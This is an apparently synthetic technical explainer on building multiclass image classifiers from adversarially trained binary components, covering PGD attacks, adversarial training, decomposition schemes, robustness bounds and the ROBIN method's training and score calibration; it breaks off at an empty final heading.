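# Combining adversarially trained binary classifiers into a multiclass model: construction, attack and evaluation

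## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and binary decompositions

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are single neural networks with one output per label. An older construction uses several binary classifiers, each of which answers one yes-or-no question such as "cat or not cat", and computes the label from all their answers. Researchers have returned to it in work on adversarial robustness, which is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label after someone deliberately alters the input. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* that a classifier with fewer possible answers is harder to fool, and that a set of robust binary classifiers can pass some of that advantage on to a multiclass task. Below, a *component* is one of the binary classifiers, and the *combined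 model* is the multiclass classifier whose label depends on all of them.

### The attacker and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) counts an attack on an image x with true label y as successful if the classifier gives the altered image x′ a label other than y, the distance between x and x′ is at most the perturbation budget ε, and x′ is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

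The meaning of the budget depends on how distance is measured. CIFAR-10, the benchmark used in most of this literature, consists of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so it contains 3,072 numbers. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. A budget of 8/255 in this norm lets the attacker change every number by about 3% of its range. The l-2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. An l-2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one number by half its range, or all of them by a little over 2/255 each. Qian and colleagues test with both budgets. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so a result for one norm can't replace a result for the other.

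Small norm-bounded changes are a simplification of what real attackers do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this setting "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to test claims against, and because a model that fails here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. They ask every proposed defence to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The perturbation budget defines the capabilities. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The attacker is usually assumed to be white-box, with access to the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence. This assumption follows the principle in cryptography that a system does not count as safe if its safety depends on keeping its design secret. *Adversarial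 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same vocabulary for newer systems.

### How the standard attack works

A white-box attacker can compute how each pixel affects the classifier's output, and so can search for x′ by following gradients. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the default for both attack and training. The attacker picks a loss L that is large when the classifier is wrong, starts from a random point within the budget, and repeats

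$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Taking only its sign moves every pixel value by the same amount, which is the steepest direction under an l-infinity budget; for l-2 the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead. The step may land outside the allowed region, and Proj pulls the point back to the nearest allowed one. For l-infinity this is just clipping: any value that has moved more than ε from its original goes back to the limit. (Despite the name, the procedure climbs the loss.)

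Two losses recur in this literature. Both start from the logits, the raw scores z that a network gives each class before a softmax turns them into probabilities. Cross-entropy is the negative log of the probability p that the network gives the true class:

$$L_{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

The margin loss is the best wrong logit minus the true one:

$$L_{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

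*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses an objective of this second kind. Its appeal is that its sign shows whether the attack has succeeded, with a positive value meaning success. On most models the two losses do about equally well, but cross-entropy can fail badly. If a network's logits are very large, the computed probability of the true class rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model that classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. A careful PGD variant using cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy only to 79.7%. The same variant with a rescaled margin loss, aimed at each wrong class in turn, reduced the same model's accuracy to 41.2%.

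The margin loss is not always the better choice either. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared attacks that use a single loss with attacks that switch between losses during a run. The margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, but it sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Alternating the two lowered measured accuracy by about one percentage point more.

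The starting point also matters, so attackers run PGD from several random points (random restarts) and keep any success. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example with a one-dimensional input and three classes. One wrong class overtakes the true class at the left end of the allowed interval. The other gets closer to the true class towards the right end but never overtakes it. If PGD with the margin loss starts in the right half, it moves to the right end and stops there without succeeding. One random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and two have a 75% chance. A multi-targeted attack, which runs once towards each wrong class, always succeeds in this example. It has no such guarantee for deep networks, although it often works better in practice.

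### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the worst loss the attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \,:\, \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

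Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. For each batch of images, training runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem implies that these updates reduce the outer objective if the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the procedure still works in practice, and it is one of the few defences that later attacks have weakened but not defeated.

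Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' large network classified 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. When someone trains a binary component this way, the label y becomes yes or no, and the inner attack is designed to flip that one answer. Each component therefore learns to resist attacks on itself alone, but the attack that matters at test time targets the combined model.

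Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Measuring it exactly would require finding the worst allowed perturbation for every image. Actual attacks miss some perturbations that work, so reported values are upper estimates. These estimates can fall considerably when the attack takes more steps. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 56.1% accuracy against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. It kept 64.2% against seven-step attacks computed on a separately trained copy, which an attacker without the weights might try.

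If evaluators count an image as misclassified once any attack succeeds on it, trying more attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry's group released for public challenge had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%. Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 44.03%, and Croce and Hein, using a different set of attacks, to 44.04%. This close agreement is decent evidence that the true value isn't far below, but it isn't proof. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, gave a lower figure than originally reported for 48 of 49 published deterministic models, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and only for the images it covers.

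### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence can score well because its gradients mislead the attack, even though adversarial examples remain as plentiful as before. This is called gradient masking. The rounding problem with cross-entropy described above is an accidental form of it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe other causes, such as operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from one leading conference whose white-box robustness was claimed but not proved. Seven relied on such effects, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

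Athalye and colleagues also list signs, any one of which points to a faulty attack. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or an attack without gradients may beat one that uses them. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. A larger perturbation budget may fail to help the attacker, or an unlimited one may fail to bring accuracy to zero. The absence of these signs is weaker evidence that the attack is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask gradients without showing the usual signs.

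The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues regard results against any other kind of attack as of very limited use, because existing attacks and their default settings were developed for existing models. Attacks meant to be adaptive can still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although almost all had already been tested with attacks that their own authors considered adaptive. Often those authors had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how theirs differed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace designing an attack for each defence. Croce and Hein likewise offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test for a new defence.

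### Three ways to split a task

Suppose the task has four classes: cat, dog, ship and truck.

**One-versus-rest** uses one component for each of the four classes, separating that class from the other three. The label is the class whose component gives the highest score. If the scores for an image are 1.2 for cat, 0.4 for dog, −2.1 for ship and −3.0 for truck, both the cat and dog scores are positive, and the label is cat because its score is higher. To change the label to dog, an attacker has to close the gap of 0.8 by lowering the cat score, raising the dog score, or doing both with the same perturbation. ROBIN, the method of Qian and colleagues, uses this decomposition.

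**Pairwise** decomposition, or one-versus-one, uses one component for each pair of classes, so K classes need K(K−1)/2 components, which is six here and 45 for CIFAR-10. Each component votes for one of its two classes, and the class with the most votes is the label. On a picture of a cat, three components involve cats. If all three vote correctly, cat has three votes and no other class can have more than two. But if the dog-ship and dog-truck components both vote for dog, an attacker can change the label to dog by flipping only the cat-dog component, which gives dog three votes. The dog-ship and dog-truck components have to vote on this picture even though neither was trained on cats.

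A **code matrix** gives each class a string of bits and trains one component per bit. Here is a small one:

| Class | Bit 1: ship or truck? | Bit 2: dog or truck? | Bit 3: dog or ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ship | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The components' answers form a string, and the label is the class whose row differs from it in the fewest places. With this matrix, a single wrong bit can leave the label undecided. If the components output 100 for a cat, for example, the rows for cat, ship and truck are all one bit away. Longer strings can keep the rows far enough apart that the nearest row is still the right one after a mistake, which is why the method is called error-correcting output codes. One-versus-rest fits the same scheme, with a single 1 in each row of the matrix, but it compares scores instead of bits.

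The rule that combines the components' answers matters a great deal to an attacker. Votes and bits change in jumps, so a small change to a pixel almost always leaves the vote count the same. The count's gradient is then zero, and standard PGD on the final output makes no progress, even when every component has useful gradients. One-versus-rest avoids this problem because its scores vary smoothly, but an attack still has to choose which components' scores to change and in which direction.

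A multiclass model built from robust binary classifiers is not necessarily robust. Suppose each of ten one-versus-rest classifiers is correct under any allowed perturbation on 95% of images. If no two fail on the same image, all ten are robust on only half the images. The combined model may still be right on many of the others, since it needs only the true class to score highest, and a perturbation that fools one classifier may have little effect on the rest. Qian and colleagues think this happens in ROBIN because the classifiers' gradients point in different directions, which makes it hard for an attacker to change several outputs at once. There are two possible explanations for that difficulty. Few perturbations within the budget may fool the combined model, in which case combining robust binary classifiers does make the multiclass model more robust. Or many such perturbations may exist,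 but gradient-based attacks designed for single networks could be poor at finding them. ROBIN's reported gains on the larger networks are 1 to 3 percentage points, about as much as better attacks reduced the reported robust accuracy of Mądry's public model.

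## Deciding whether to split the task into binary ones

The argument for splitting the task starts from the claim that a classifier with fewer possible answers is harder to fool. This claim has to be tested by experiment because it depends on which classifier training produces. Other parts of the argument can be proved in a few lines.

### Does a network with fewer labels resist attack better?

Qian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They picked a target class, say cat, and placed the other nine classes after it in random order. They then trained nine networks on the same images with different labels. The two-label network distinguished cat from everything else. The three-label network distinguished cat, the second class in the order, and a merged class of the remaining eight. The series continued up to a network with all ten labels. Every network was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer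 image classifier, adversarially trained with ten PGD steps and an l-2 budget of 0.5. Twenty random orderings gave 180 networks.

Mistaking a dog for a truck is an error for the ten-label network but not for the cat-or-not network. The binary network would therefore get a better score under ordinary scoring even if both networks separated cats from everything else equally well. To avoid this, Qian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it made a network mistake a cat for something else or something else for a cat. All nine networks are then tested on the same binary task and differ only in their training labels.

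Going from ten labels to six made little difference to robust accuracy. Going down to four and then two raised it clearly. On clean images there was no such benefit: when Qian and colleagues trained the same series without attacks, the networks with more labels did about as well on the cat question as the binary one, or slightly better. (Their plot of this contrast uses an l-2 budget of 1, twice the training budget.)

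Detailed labels carry more information, since "dog" describes a picture more fully than "not a cat" does, but a binary network trains on exactly the distinction being tested. The extra information seems to matter slightly more on clean images, and training on only the tested distinction matters more under attack. One possible reason is that adversarial training of a ten-label network also has to make boundaries such as dog-truck robust, even though this test doesn't measure them.

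However, some of the gain may come from the scoring. Nine in ten CIFAR-10 images do not show the target class, so a network that always predicted "not a cat" would have 90% robust accuracy at any budget. If a network assigns cat a probability of 0.3 and every other class less than that, the ten-label network predicts "cat", the class with the highest probability. A binary network with the same probability for cat predicts "not a cat", and is right 70% of the time. Adversarially trained networks are probably uncertain more often than normally trained ones, so this effect would be larger in the robust experiment than in the clean one. Qian and colleagues balanced the yes and no images when they trained ROBIN's components, but they don't mention balancing in their description of the class-count experiment. Any gain from this effect won't carry over to a combined model, which picks the highest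 of ten scores just as the ten-label network does.

Few other studies isolate the number of labels in this way. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured robust accuracy both on multiclass tasks and on every pair of classes. Kernel machines classify an input by its weighted similarity to the training examples. The study's largest differences, up to 40 percentage points on multiclass tasks and up to 70 on binary ones, are between kernel machines and normally trained neural networks. These differences show how much the type of model matters within each kind of task, so they aren't evidence that binary tasks are easier to defend. Comparing the same model's robust accuracy on multiclass and pairwise tasks wouldn't provide that evidence either, because the pairwise task leaves out most of the wrong labels and therefore most of the possible errors.

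### What can be proved without an experiment

B(x) is the set of images the attacker may turn x into. A classifier is *robustly right* on x if it gives the correct label to every image in B(x), and its robust error R is the share of images on which it isn't robustly right.

Take any multiclass classifier f and collapse its labels into a binary classifier g, which answers "yes" when f answers "cat" and "no" when f gives any other label. If f is robustly right on x, its label is correct everywhere in B(x), so g's answer is correct everywhere in B(x) as well. Hence g can only fail where f fails:

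$$R(g) \le R(f)$$

Applying this to the best possible multiclass classifier shows that the lowest achievable robust error on the binary task is never higher than on the full task. The same holds for any other grouping, such as animals against vehicles. The binary classifier g avoids f's robust errors on images where the attacker can change f's label only within a group, such as from dog to truck when the groups are cat and not-cat. If every robust error of f involves cats, the cat-or-not classifier has the same robust error as f.

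Scoring the ten-label network only on the cat boundary amounts to scoring the collapsed classifier g, so the experiment compared g with a binary network trained directly on the cat question. The proof guarantees that *some* binary classifier is at least as good as g, but not that training will find it, and the clean images show that it may not. The same proof applies there, with B(x) containing only x, yet the collapsed ten-label network did slightly better than the binary one. The experiment therefore adds to the proof by showing that direct training gives the better binary classifier when the training is adversarial.

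Some applications need only a binary answer. Qian and colleagues mention airport screening, where a system has to flag dangerous items but doesn't have to name them. That is a reason to train a classifier directly on the binary question, with no need to combine it with others. If the task needs a ten-class label, it also needs an argument that what holds for the binary components holds for the combined model.

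Suppose every component is robustly right on an image x, and consider any x′ in B(x). In a one-versus-rest model, where a positive score means yes, the true class has a positive score at x′ and all other classes have negative ones, so the true class has the highest. In pairwise voting the true class wins all K − 1 of its contests, and every other class loses at least one. In a code matrix the components' answers match the true class's row exactly, and they match no other row as long as all the rows differ. Under all three rules, the combined model can fail on x only if at least one component fails somewhere in B(x). Adding up the images on which components fail gives

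$$R(\text{combined}) \le R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n$$

for n components. Ten components with a robust error of 4% each thus guarantee a robust accuracy of only 60%. A one-versus-rest model really can do this badly, if the failures all fall on different images and each is a false "yes" with a higher score than the true class has.

An error of 4% is also less impressive here than it sounds, because with ten equally common classes, a one-vs-rest component that always answers "no" has a robust error of only 10%. Adding the errors of ten such components gives a bound of 100% on the combined robust error, which guarantees nothing. The same calculation gives a slightly tighter bound for pairwise components, since only nine of the 45 involve an image's true class. If each has a robust error of 4% on its own two classes, the combined robust error is at most 36%.

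For one-versus-rest, the two arguments together show that the best possible multiclass robust error is at least the largest of the components' best errors and at most their sum. If the best achievable error is 4% for each of ten components, the best multiclass error is between 4% and 40%, a range far too wide to decide whether splitting is worthwhile.

### One perturbation for all components

Much of this width comes from treating the components as if the attacker could perturb the image differently for each. In fact they all receive the same altered image. A small example shows what this changes. Suppose the attacker controls one number δ between −1 and 1, and the scores on a picture of a cat are

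$$s_{cat} = 0.5 + \delta, \qquad s_{dog} = -0.5 + \delta$$

At δ = −1 the cat score is −0.5, and the cat component wrongly outputs "no". At δ = 1 the dog score is 0.5, and the dog component wrongly outputs "yes". The attacker can fool either component, but the cat score is always 1 higher than the dog score, so the combined model's label never changes.

The same thing happens with losses. Give each component a loss that is positive when its answer is wrong: −s for the cat component and s for the dog component. Each loss can reach 0.5, so the two separate maxima add up to 1. But the sum of the two losses is −1 whatever the attacker does. In general, for components c with losses L,

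$$\max_{\delta} \sum_c L_c(x+\delta) \;\le\; \sum_c \max_{\delta} L_c(x+\delta)$$

because no single δ can do better for the attacker than choosing the worst δ for every component separately. The left side is what a real attacker can achieve. The right side is what one gets from training or certifying the components one at a time.

*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) analyzes both sides of the inequality for a one-versus-rest model with certificates. The components are boosted trees, each of which compares individual pixel values with thresholds and returns a number. A class's score is the sum over its trees. For training, Andriushchenko and Hein use the right side of the inequality, which is an upper bound on the true objective. They point out that the true objective can't be separated by class, because one perturbation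 affects all the losses, but the upper bound can, so they can train the K components independently and in parallel. ROBIN's independent training has the same structure, except that PGD only approximates each maximum, so the total is no longer a guaranteed bound. In both cases, some of the training may go toward resisting perturbations that fool one component but would leave the combined label unchanged.

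For certification they go back to the shared perturbation. An image with label y is safe if

$$\min_{c \ne y} \; \min_{\delta} \; \big[ F_y(x+\delta) - F_c(x+\delta) \big] > 0$$

where F is a class's score. The difference between two sums of trees is again a sum of trees, so a method that certifies a binary classifier can check the true class against each of the K − 1 others in turn. In the cat-and-dog example this difference is 1, and the image passes. Taking the worst cat score (−0.5) and the worst dog score (0.5) separately gives a difference of −1, and the certificate fails on an image that is in fact safe.

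Finding the minimum is harder for deeper trees. A decision stump is a tree with a single threshold, so it depends on only one pixel. An l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel independently, so the exact minimum for stumps can be found by solving a small problem for each pixel and adding the results. For deeper trees, exact minimisation is NP-hard, so in practice the computing time can grow very rapidly with the number of trees. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore find the worst perturbation for each tree separately. This is the same relaxation as before, applied to trees, and it still gives a valid guarantee.

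They also measured how much the relaxation overestimates the robust error. On MNIST (handwritten digits), with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, their one-versus-rest trees had an exact robust error of 12.5% and a tree-by-tree bound of 15.8%. On Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), with a budget of 0.1, the exact value was 23.2% and the bound was 25.9%. The exact calculations took 5.5 and 3.3 days, while each bound took less than five seconds. Since the tree-by-tree bound also treats the two competing classes separately, comparing each class's worst score separately would have added at most about three percentage points in these cases. But these trees had been trained to make this bound small. For normally trained trees that tell the digit 2 from the digit 6, the exact robust error was 89.6% and the bound was 100%.

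On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the one-versus-rest trees had a certified robust error of 74.7%, against 68.0% for the best single convolutional network in Andriushchenko and Hein's comparison. Trees are poorly suited to photographs, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of splitting the task. The work does establish that a one-versus-rest model can have a real certificate, provided that the certificate compares the classes' scores under the same perturbation.

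### What the binary tasks leave out

The best possible robust error on the full task cannot always be worked out from the best possible robust error on every binary task, at least for classifiers that may answer at random. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example of three images.

Let u, v and w be three images from three different classes, all equally common. A randomised classifier gives each class a probability at every point, and the attacker moves an image to the allowed point where its true class has the lowest probability. Let q_u be the probability that u is classified correctly after the attack, and define q_v and q_w in the same way. If the attacker can move both u and v to the same point, the probabilities of their two classes there sum to at most 1, so q_u + q_v ≤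 1.

Suppose first that each pair of images has such a point in common, but that no point is within reach of all three. Then

$$q_u + q_v \le 1, \qquad q_u + q_w \le 1, \qquad q_v + q_w \le 1$$

Adding these up and dividing by 2 gives q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 3/2, so the average is at most 1/2. The classifier reaches 1/2 by tossing a fair coin between the two possible classes wherever two budgets overlap. The best robust error is therefore 1/2.

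Now suppose that one point is within reach of all three images. The classifier has to divide its probability among the three classes there, so q_u + q_v + q_w ≤ 1, and the average is at most 1/3. Always naming the same class achieves this bound, so the best robust error is 2/3.

The binary tasks are identical in the two situations. Each pair of classes has two images with overlapping budgets, so the best error is 1/2. For each one-versus-rest task, the best choice is to answer "no" everywhere, which gives an error of 1/3.

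| Best possible result | Budgets overlap only in pairs | All three share a point |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error, each pairwise task | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Robust error, each one-versus-rest task | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Robust error, three classes, randomised classifier | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Robust error, three classes, deterministic classifier | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Average cross-entropy, three classes | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |

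The difference between the two situations appears only for randomised classifiers, and it depends on the norm. A deterministic classifier can be robustly right on only one of the three images in either situation, since any two of them conflict. With an l-infinity budget, the allowed sets are boxes, and boxes that overlap in pairs always share a common point, so the first situation can't arise. It can arise with an l-2 budget. For example, three discs of radius 1 whose centres form a triangle with sides of 1.9 overlap in pairs but share no common point. If the sides shrink to 1.7, the discs share a point, and the best randomised error rises from 1/2 to 2/3 while the binary tasks stay the same.

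The best achievable accuracy also depends on the class frequencies. Dai and colleagues show that it is the largest of the three frequencies if all three budgets share a point, and the larger of that frequency and 1/2 if the budgets overlap only in pairs. (The paper labels both expressions as losses, but under its own linear program they are accuracies.) The two cases therefore give the same accuracy once one class makes up at least half of the data.

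For a whole dataset, Dai and colleagues record the overlaps in a *conflict hypergraph*. Each image is a vertex, and a set of images from different classes forms a hyperedge if some point is within reach of all of them. A linear program then gives the best robust accuracy any classifier can achieve on those images. It maximises the average q, subject to the q values in every hyperedge adding up to at most 1. The difficulty is that ten classes of 1,000 images each give about 10^30 sets to check.

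Dai and colleagues therefore also compute lower bounds on the error that take less computation. One option is to ignore all hyperedges above a certain size. This is equivalent to a game in which the attacker has to give the classifier a short list of classes that includes the true one. With lists of two, a classifier facing the three-way overlap can always rule out one class, so the problem reduces to the one with only pairwise overlaps. Another option keeps only the lowest possible error for each pair of classes. They found that dropping the large hyperedges gave bounds close to the true optimum at the budgets people use in practice, whereas bounds from the binary errors alone were "very loose". The overlaps between pairs of images therefore contain most of the information needed for a good bound, but much of it is lost when only the pairwise error rates are kept.

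With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the three-way overlap matters for deterministic networks too, because the loss depends on the probabilities they output. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) treated the error-rate version of the problem with optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended the approach to cross-entropy and other losses. Only the quantity to optimise changes; there is still one constraint for every set of overlapping budgets. The last row of the table shows the result for the three-image example.

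They also tried leaving out the larger overlaps, on 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Allowing three classes to interact gave higher lower bounds than allowing two, but only slightly higher at small budgets, presumably because few points are then within reach of three different digits. Splitting a task into pairs therefore misses less of the interaction between classes when the budget is small compared with the distance between them.

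These optima apply to a fixed set of images and to every conceivable classifier, including ones that no network would learn. Comparing them with trained networks still gives some encouragement for splitting. Dai and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks fell much further short of the optimum on multiclass tasks than earlier work had found on binary ones. Overlapping budgets can't explain that shortfall, since the optimum already accounts for them. The way a multiclass network is built and trained must therefore cause part of its drop in accuracy under attack, and a different construction might recover some of that accuracy. Testing whether binary components do so requires training the combined model and attacking all of its components at once, because their separate error rates aren't enough to tell.

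## Training one-versus-rest classifiers and combining their scores

Building a combined model with ROBIN takes one round of adversarial training per class. Qian and colleagues' procedure for ten classes is as follows.

1. Choose a class, say cat, and relabel the training set so that every cat has the label 1 and every other image has the label 0.
2. Take a batch of images and run PGD on them, within the budget, against the cat network's own loss.
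3. Update the cat network's weights using the altered images. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the planned number of epochs (passes through the training set).
4. Store the network, then go back to step 1 with the next class and a new network.
5. To classify a new image, run it through all ten networks and return the class with the highest score.

The attack in step 2 is simpler than an attack on a multiclass network. Let s be the cat network's score, with a positive value meaning yes. The loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) on a cat and log(1 + e^s) on anything else, so PGD lowers s on cats and raises it on other images. The loss gradient always points along −∇s or +∇s. Since PGD uses only the direction, cross-entropy and the margin loss lead to the same steps, unless rounding turns the gradient into zero. There is also only one wrong answer, so the attack can't aim at the wrong target. It can still get stuck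 in a local maximum. (ROBIN perturbs positive and negative images alike, whereas some related defences perturb only the negative ones.)

A perturbation that fools one component may not change the combined label, and step 2 does not check for this. *An Ensemble Approach Towards Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives an example from Fashion-MNIST, in a model with one component per pair of classes. On one image, the pullover-coat component gave pullover a value of −0.89 and coat −1.58, where a higher value means less evidence against the class. An adversarial perturbation moved both values to −1.39, which left that component undecided. But another component gave coat −1.62 on the perturbed image, so the full model still returned pullover.

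For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each component trains for 80 epochs using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 0.0005 and ten PGD steps per attack. The learning rate is 0.1 for the first 40 epochs and lower after that. ResNet-50 trains for 150 epochs, and the small MNIST network for 20. Qian and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for the multiclass baseline.

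Training starts on clean images and phases in the adversarial ones. At epoch t of T, the adversarial share of each batch is

$$r_t = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\pi t / T)\big)$$

With T = 80, the share of adversarial images is 15% at epoch 20, 50% at epoch 40, 85% at epoch 60 and 100% at the end. It averages 18% over the first 40 epochs, when the learning rate is high, and 82% over the last 40. Over the whole run, a component therefore trains on about as many clean images as adversarial ones, whereas Mądry and colleagues' formulation replaces every clean image with an adversarial one.

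### Nine negatives for every positive

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each binary classifier trains on 5,000 positive and 45,000 negative images. A network that gives every image a 10% probability of being a cat has an average cross-entropy of 0.33, whatever the attacker does. On balanced data, the best constant output is 50%, with a loss of 0.69, so a network can reduce its loss more by learning to tell the classes apart.

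Qian and colleagues therefore repeat positive images and leave out some negative ones until each batch has equal numbers of both. They compared ROBIN with and without this balancing, using ResNet-18 trained with an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Budget at test time | Accuracy without balancing | Accuracy with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 76.0% | 80.5% |
| 4/255 | 62.0% | 64.0% |
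| 6/255 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 8/255 | 46.5% | 44.8% |
| 10/255 | 38.1% | 35.9% |

Balancing raised accuracy by 4.5 points on clean images and lowered it by 1.7 points at the training budget, and the two versions were equally accurate at about 6/255. The trade-off was smaller with a training budget of 4/255, where balancing raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 87.4% and lowered robust accuracy at 4/255 from 63.9% to 62.6%. Under l-2 budgets, balancing raised both accuracies. However, the l-2 robust accuracies in this comparison are more than ten points above the paper's main results for nominally the same setting, so they show at best the direction of the effect.

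The loss of robustness may come from repeating the cat images. If a balanced epoch still has 50,000 images, each cat image appears five times, while only 56% of the other images appear at all. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit, so a component trained five times as often on the same 5,000 cat images may resist attacks on those images but not on new ones. Qian and colleagues did not test this explanation.

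Balancing also shifts the scores. An ideal component trained on the original data outputs the log-odds of its class, log(p/(1 − p)). If the class makes up a share π of the data, balancing adds

$$\log \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

to that score. With ten equally common classes this is log 9 ≈ 2.2 for every component, so the highest score stays the highest. With unequal classes the shifts differ. A class with 30% of the data gains 0.85 and a class with 2% gains 3.9, so the combined model favours rare classes unless someone subtracts these constants before comparing the scores.

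### Comparing scores from separate networks

ROBIN's last step assumes that a score of 2 from the cat network means the same as a score of 2 from the dog network. This would be true with unlimited data, ordinary training and sufficiently flexible networks, because each network would output the true log-odds of its class. The most probable class would then have the highest score. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, chose their loss partly because it has this property. In practice, the networks train on finite data from different random starting weights, and ROBIN's training never compares one network's score with another's.

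Suppose that for a picture of a cat, the cat network outputs a score of 2.0 and the dog network 3.0. These scores correspond to probabilities of 88% and 95%, so the label is dog. Suppose also that on held-out images, 88% of those scored 2.0 by the cat network are cats, but only 73% of those scored 3.0 by the dog network are dogs. A probability of 73% corresponds to a score of 1.0, so the dog network is overconfident by a factor of three. Dividing its scores by three reduces the dog score to 1.0, below the cat score of 2.0, and the label becomes cat.

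Dividing the dog network's scores by three doesn't change their signs, so its yes-or-no answers and its robust accuracy on its own task stay the same. But the combined model's label changes, so its accuracy depends on how each network scales its scores, which the networks' yes-or-no accuracy doesn't measure.

The correction also makes some dog images easier to attack. If an image has a dog score of 3.0 and a cat score of 0.5, the division lowers the dog score to 1.0 and shrinks its lead from 2.5 to 0.5. The attacker's influence on the dog score is also divided by 3, but the influence on the cat score is unchanged, so a perturbation that raises the cat score by 0.6 is now enough to change the label.

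A more general recalibration fits a scale and an offset for each component:

$$\tilde{s}_k = a_k s_k + b_k$$

For ten classes, this means choosing 20 numbers, for example by minimising the multiclass cross-entropy on held-out images with the networks fixed. The fit should probably include images attacked through the whole combined model, because a network well calibrated on clean images may be badly calibrated on attacked ones. It should also use the raw scores, because after a sigmoid, scores of 20 and 30 both round to 1 in single precision, which creates ties and removes the gradient that an evaluator needs.

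ROBIN's published algorithm compares raw scores without recalibrating them, so its results don't show how much recalibration would help. In an older comparison that Andriushchenko and Hein cite, well-tuned one-versus-rest classifiers did no worse than more elaborate multiclass methods, which gives some reason to expect only a modest benefit from recalibration. But that comparison measured accuracy on unaltered data, whereas attackers look for images on which the classifier for a wrong class scores too high.

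The alternative is to make the scores comparable during training. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023), which studies how to recognise inputs from unknown classes, not attacks, gives three reasons why one-versus-rest training is difficult: sigmoids saturate easily, so gradients vanish at extreme scores; negative examples far outnumber positive ones; and inaccurate binary probabilities don't combine into accurate multiclass ones, especially with many classes. Its remedy is to add the cross-entropy of the combined output to the binary losses. This extra term penalises the model when, for example, it gives a cat a higher dog score than cat score. The binary classifiers then have to be trained together, which loses ROBIN's main practical convenience.

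### Components for hard classes

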